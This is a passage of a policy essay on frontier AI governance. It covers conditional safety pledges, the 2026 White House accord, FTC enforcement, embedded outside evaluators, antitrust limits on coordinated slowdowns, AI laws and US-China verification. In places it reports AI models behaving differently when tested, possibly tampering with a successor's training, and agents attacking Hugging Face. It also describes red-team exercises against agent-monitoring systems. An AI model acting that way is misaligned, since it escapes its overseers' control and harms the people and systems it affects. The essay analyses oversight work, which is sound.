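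### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises are the easiest for a company to make, and Anthropic lists three in Appendix A of its safety policy. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said in November that it had reached that threshold, so its obligations under these two promises now depend mainly on its competitors.

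One promise applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Requiring a clear lead removes most of the competitive risk of delaying, since a company that far ahead can wait without losing its place. But the promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and leads in AI rarely last more than a few months.

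Another duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such models, or are about to, can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. One careless or secretive company would release it from this duty. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to make a convincing case, the chance that all four could would be 41 per cent.

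The remaining promise applies when a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Matching of this kind could spread a good filter through the industry, but not a pause.

If every company adopted the promise about competitors' safeguards, they could all keep it whether they were all careful or all careless. To reach the careful outcome, one company would have to act first, or all of them would have to act together. Anthropic offers a partial first step by publishing evidence of its own safeguards and hoping that others do the same.

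It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, and will have to use its best judgement. This is a serious weakness, because a company that wants to keep going will reach the same conclusion as one that honestly can't see what its competitors are doing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies made a promise together. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and sells frontier models should have four layers of control:

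1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

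When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The four non-American companies near the bottom of the *AI Safety Index* (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) are also outside the accord.

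Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the pact by the standards of the American committee that reviews foreign investments. It was written by a former committee official who negotiated binding agreements with companies. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and no lawyer could prove that a company had violated a statement worded that way. They used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. The pact also doesn't change what a company earns by pushing ahead.

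The text has one firmer sentence, at the end. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that the controls are critical whether or not a law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is very hard to read as only an opinion about what companies should do.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* dismisses the 308-word accord as a list of things the companies already did, and says it falls short of what they had publicly asked for that same month. The criticism applies more to the internal teams than to the outside auditors. On 3 December, officials met the signatories again, with Musk's SpaceX in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They also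 agreed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by then.

Those deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. One company could hire a strict auditor for a year while another hires a lenient one for a week. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so a company can comply fully and still race its competitors.

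### Putting a price on a broken promise

American consumer law might supply the penalty the accord lacks, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. When seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on handling Europeans' data. It judges a company's statements by the overall impression they would give a reasonable consumer, so a few vague words don't necessarily protect the company. State attorneys general have nearly the same power.

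The same reasoning should apply to the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also thinks the FTC could punish broken promises. The agency is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

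But a law against deception does not punish a company for openly dropping a commitment. A signatory that announced it would no longer use an outside auditor would not be deceiving anyone from then on. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in much this way, publicly and before the promise had required a pause. For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain only an order requiring the company to change its conduct, with fines if it disobeys.

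A clearer penalty for breaking a safety pledge could do much to make restraint hold. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues extended the race model described earlier by letting developers choose whether to join an agreement to work safely. The other developers or an institution punish those that join and then cut corners. Punishing all risk-taking can do harm in this model, because in some races the benefits of faster development outweigh the danger. Punishing only those who break a pledge worked well in every version of the short race that Han and colleagues considered.

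Case A shows why a sanction of this kind can work. A developer there gains 16.5 by going fast, whatever the rival does (64 instead of 47.5, or 32.5 instead of 16). Suppose both developers can sign a pledge to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign, and a signatory who breaks it pays a fine. If the fine is more than 16.5, both do best by signing and keeping the pledge. Neither risks anything by signing, because the pledge doesn't apply if the other refuses.

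The pledge has to be conditional in this way because a developer that bound itself while its rival stayed free would end up with 16 instead of 32.5, so it would refuse to sign. The fine also has to be larger if cheating might go undetected. If the chance of detection is one half, the fine must exceed 33, a third of the whole prize. No proposed penalty for breaking the White House accord comes close to that, and companies that never signed would owe nothing.

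### Evaluators inside the companies

Better detection makes any fine more effective and helps companies that would hold back if they could see others doing the same. In his September essay, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any promise about pace.

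Outsiders used to test models mostly once they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious damage while its developer uses it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than they usually do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before outsiders would have tested a finished model.

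The companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms of access. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

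Ten days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

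Evaluators with inside access have found faults. In March and October, METR reported on two exercises in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking a company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second, which included an employee of Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR has also published reviews of the sections on misaligned models and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

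OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and testing its monitoring |
| Transluce | Six weeks of checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
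| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

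Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something important, readers can at least find out what needs further investigation.

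Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well, but says that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He adds that OpenAI described the programme as a way of meeting the joint accord and did not mention the stronger September pledge. If so, the accord may have given the company an easier standard to meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gives each organisation different terms and in many cases approves the individual researchers.

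The companies also choose their evaluators, who may hope to be invited back. A company would find it awkward to drop a well-known evaluator after a critical report, but it could quietly offer less access next time. A regulator and an insurer backed INPO's inspectors, while embedded evaluators so far can rely only on publicity.

Inspectors also have a great deal of material to review. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Investigators of large incidents will probably have to rely on the kind of AI tools whose reliability is in question.

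Measures to protect trade secrets could cause another difficulty. One proposal in the October talks would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, which would make leaks less likely but would also make the companies harder to compare. A promise like Anthropic's depends on whether all its competitors have strong safeguards, so somebody has to be able to compare them.

### Agreeing on pace

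Even if evaluators could confirm that every company had slowed down, the companies would still need to agree on how much. Amodei named his September plan for doing this after *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that AI company employees had signed in July. Under the plan, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each generation safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

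Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do alone. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

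The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. If the leading AI companies agreed on a maximum speed of development, customers would wait longer for better models, and a court could treat the agreement much like one to limit production. A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of American engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept a defence based on competition itself being harmful.

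The law has good reasons to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down a technology. In 1969 the American government sued the large carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of equipment that reduces pollution, which left the public breathing dirtier air. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A court reviewing an agreement to slow down AI would want to know whether the companies were protecting the public or their profits, and they might well be doing both.

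Companies can usually share safety research or develop common tests without breaking antitrust law, because neither stops them from competing. Each may also decide separately to slow down, even for the same reason as its competitors. Anthropic, for example, broke no agreement and needed no permission when it delayed training in November. It is less clear whether a company may announce that it will slow down if others do. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its executives signaled on a public call with investors that it would stop cutting prices if its competitor did the same. Nobody has tested whether a similar offer about safety would count as an invitation to collude.

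Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting agreements on AI safety from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that companies make under government supervision for national defence. A government official could also sit in on the talks and insist that the companies discuss safety, not prices. But FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a "moat" against competitors, so the companies can't assume that the agency would be lenient.

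An exemption would make an agreement legal but would not make anyone keep it. In the worked game with a prisoner's dilemma, two developers who agreed to be careful, with nothing to enforce the agreement, would each still gain 16.5 by cheating.

### A common floor in law

A law that applies to all developers makes cutting corners less rewarding, because a company that skips a required step risks a fine. Three laws do this for frontier AI or soon will.

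| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
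| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's full set of duties applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also report to the state on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. The law makes a company's voluntary framework binding until the company publishes a new one, but it does not set a required level of safety.

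The European Union's maximum fine is far larger than California's. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion could owe the European Union $1.8 billion. California can also sue under other laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general did so in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI.

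The European rules come closest to requiring restraint. A developer can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which it may proceed only if it judges the severe risks of its model acceptable. But the developer writes the criteria for that judgement itself, much as in the voluntary frameworks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the law, but they can show compliance in another way.

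None of the three laws limits the pace of development. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider power to control the pace of frontier development. The existing laws cover much of the risk assessment part and some of the testing and audits. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as a first attempt to follow all five parts, but competitors don't have to take the same steps.

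Congress has not passed such a law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until it had gone through a federal evaluation programme. A company that released one without the evaluation would owe at least $1 million a day. Members introduced further bills after the attack on Hugging Face, while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, called for voluntary commitments instead. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

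### The case against binding rules

The companies that would have to obey the rules are also the ones best placed to write them. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. AI Central sees this as the accord's real value to its signatories, who already have the safety teams and board committees that a smaller competitor would have to build from nothing. Ferguson has made a similar complaint. Some evidence suggests that small companies have trouble being heard. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules were not public.

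Compliance weighs more heavily on small companies. Suppose it costs $20 million a year. Anthropic earns that in under three hours, but a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. California's revenue threshold is meant to prevent this, but it leaves a gap in the law, since a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply or remove the safeguards from one that somebody else has published. A threshold based only on a model's capabilities would close the gap but bring back the burden on small companies.

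A rule that suits large companies isn't necessarily a bad rule. The cost of drug trials also keeps small firms out of the market, but few people would abolish the trials for that reason. Still, the advantage to large companies is a good reason to have people other than the six signatories draft the details.

Binding rules may also become outdated. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord partly because companies can adapt it more easily than prescriptive rules. Anthropic's history partly supports his view. Within three years, the company had dropped fixed tests, safety margins and levels of safeguards that it had written down too early. A legislature would have needed much longer to make those corrections, and companies might meanwhile have been passing tests that no longer measured anything useful.

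A law can avoid some of this by requiring a developer to make a convincing case that its model is safe, without specifying which tests to use. But if the company judges its own case, the law adds little to a voluntary promise. A regulator could judge it instead, but would need staff who understand the models as well as the companies' researchers do, and the companies can pay those people far more.

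Finally, strict rules might let countries without them take the lead. This worry is weaker for rules that apply wherever a company sells than for rules that apply only where it is based. The EU AI Act covers any developer that offers its models in the European Union, so an American or Chinese company that does so must follow the same rules as a European one. Anthropic recommends that countries make their rules and standards of evidence similar to avoid a race to the bottom. But a law about sales in Europe cannot cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own use.

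### Agreement between states

The United States and China have so far agreed on little that would slow either country's AI development. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI.

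Relations had warmed a little by September 2026, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. The White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline wouldn't oblige either country to hold back, but it could stop one government from mistaking an accident with runaway agents for an attack. It would also give both governments some practice in telling each other bad news.

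Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on advanced chip exports. In the terms Askell and her co-authors use, those limits reduce America's exposure, since it would still be ahead if an agreement collapsed. But they also reduce the shared upside, because an agreement is less attractive to China if it means promising to stay in second place. A deal might have to relax the limits in return for inspections, and it is hard to imagine the current American government offering that.

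Computing power is the easiest thing to verify. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a data centre that large and the power lines that serve it. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also count the chips as they leave the factory. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips in each data centre with the number sold.

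Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. The same computers can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run safety tests, and a developer breaking the agreement could divide a training run among several smaller sites to hide it. Inspectors would need access to usage records, or special equipment on the chips that reported how they were used, and both sides would have to trust that equipment.

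A limit on computing power would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same machines. In an example from Anthropic's policy, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their effective resources grow ninefold. If a treaty froze computing power, efficiency gains would still triple those resources each year, so they would grow ninefold in two years instead of one. By this measure, the treaty would only halve the pace of progress.

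To slow AI development further, the two governments would have to lower the limit each year or let inspectors watch the research. But research is what each government would most like to hide from the other. The Soviet Union refused American inspectors during the test ban talks because it thought they would spy, and inspectors in an AI laboratory could hardly avoid learning its secrets.
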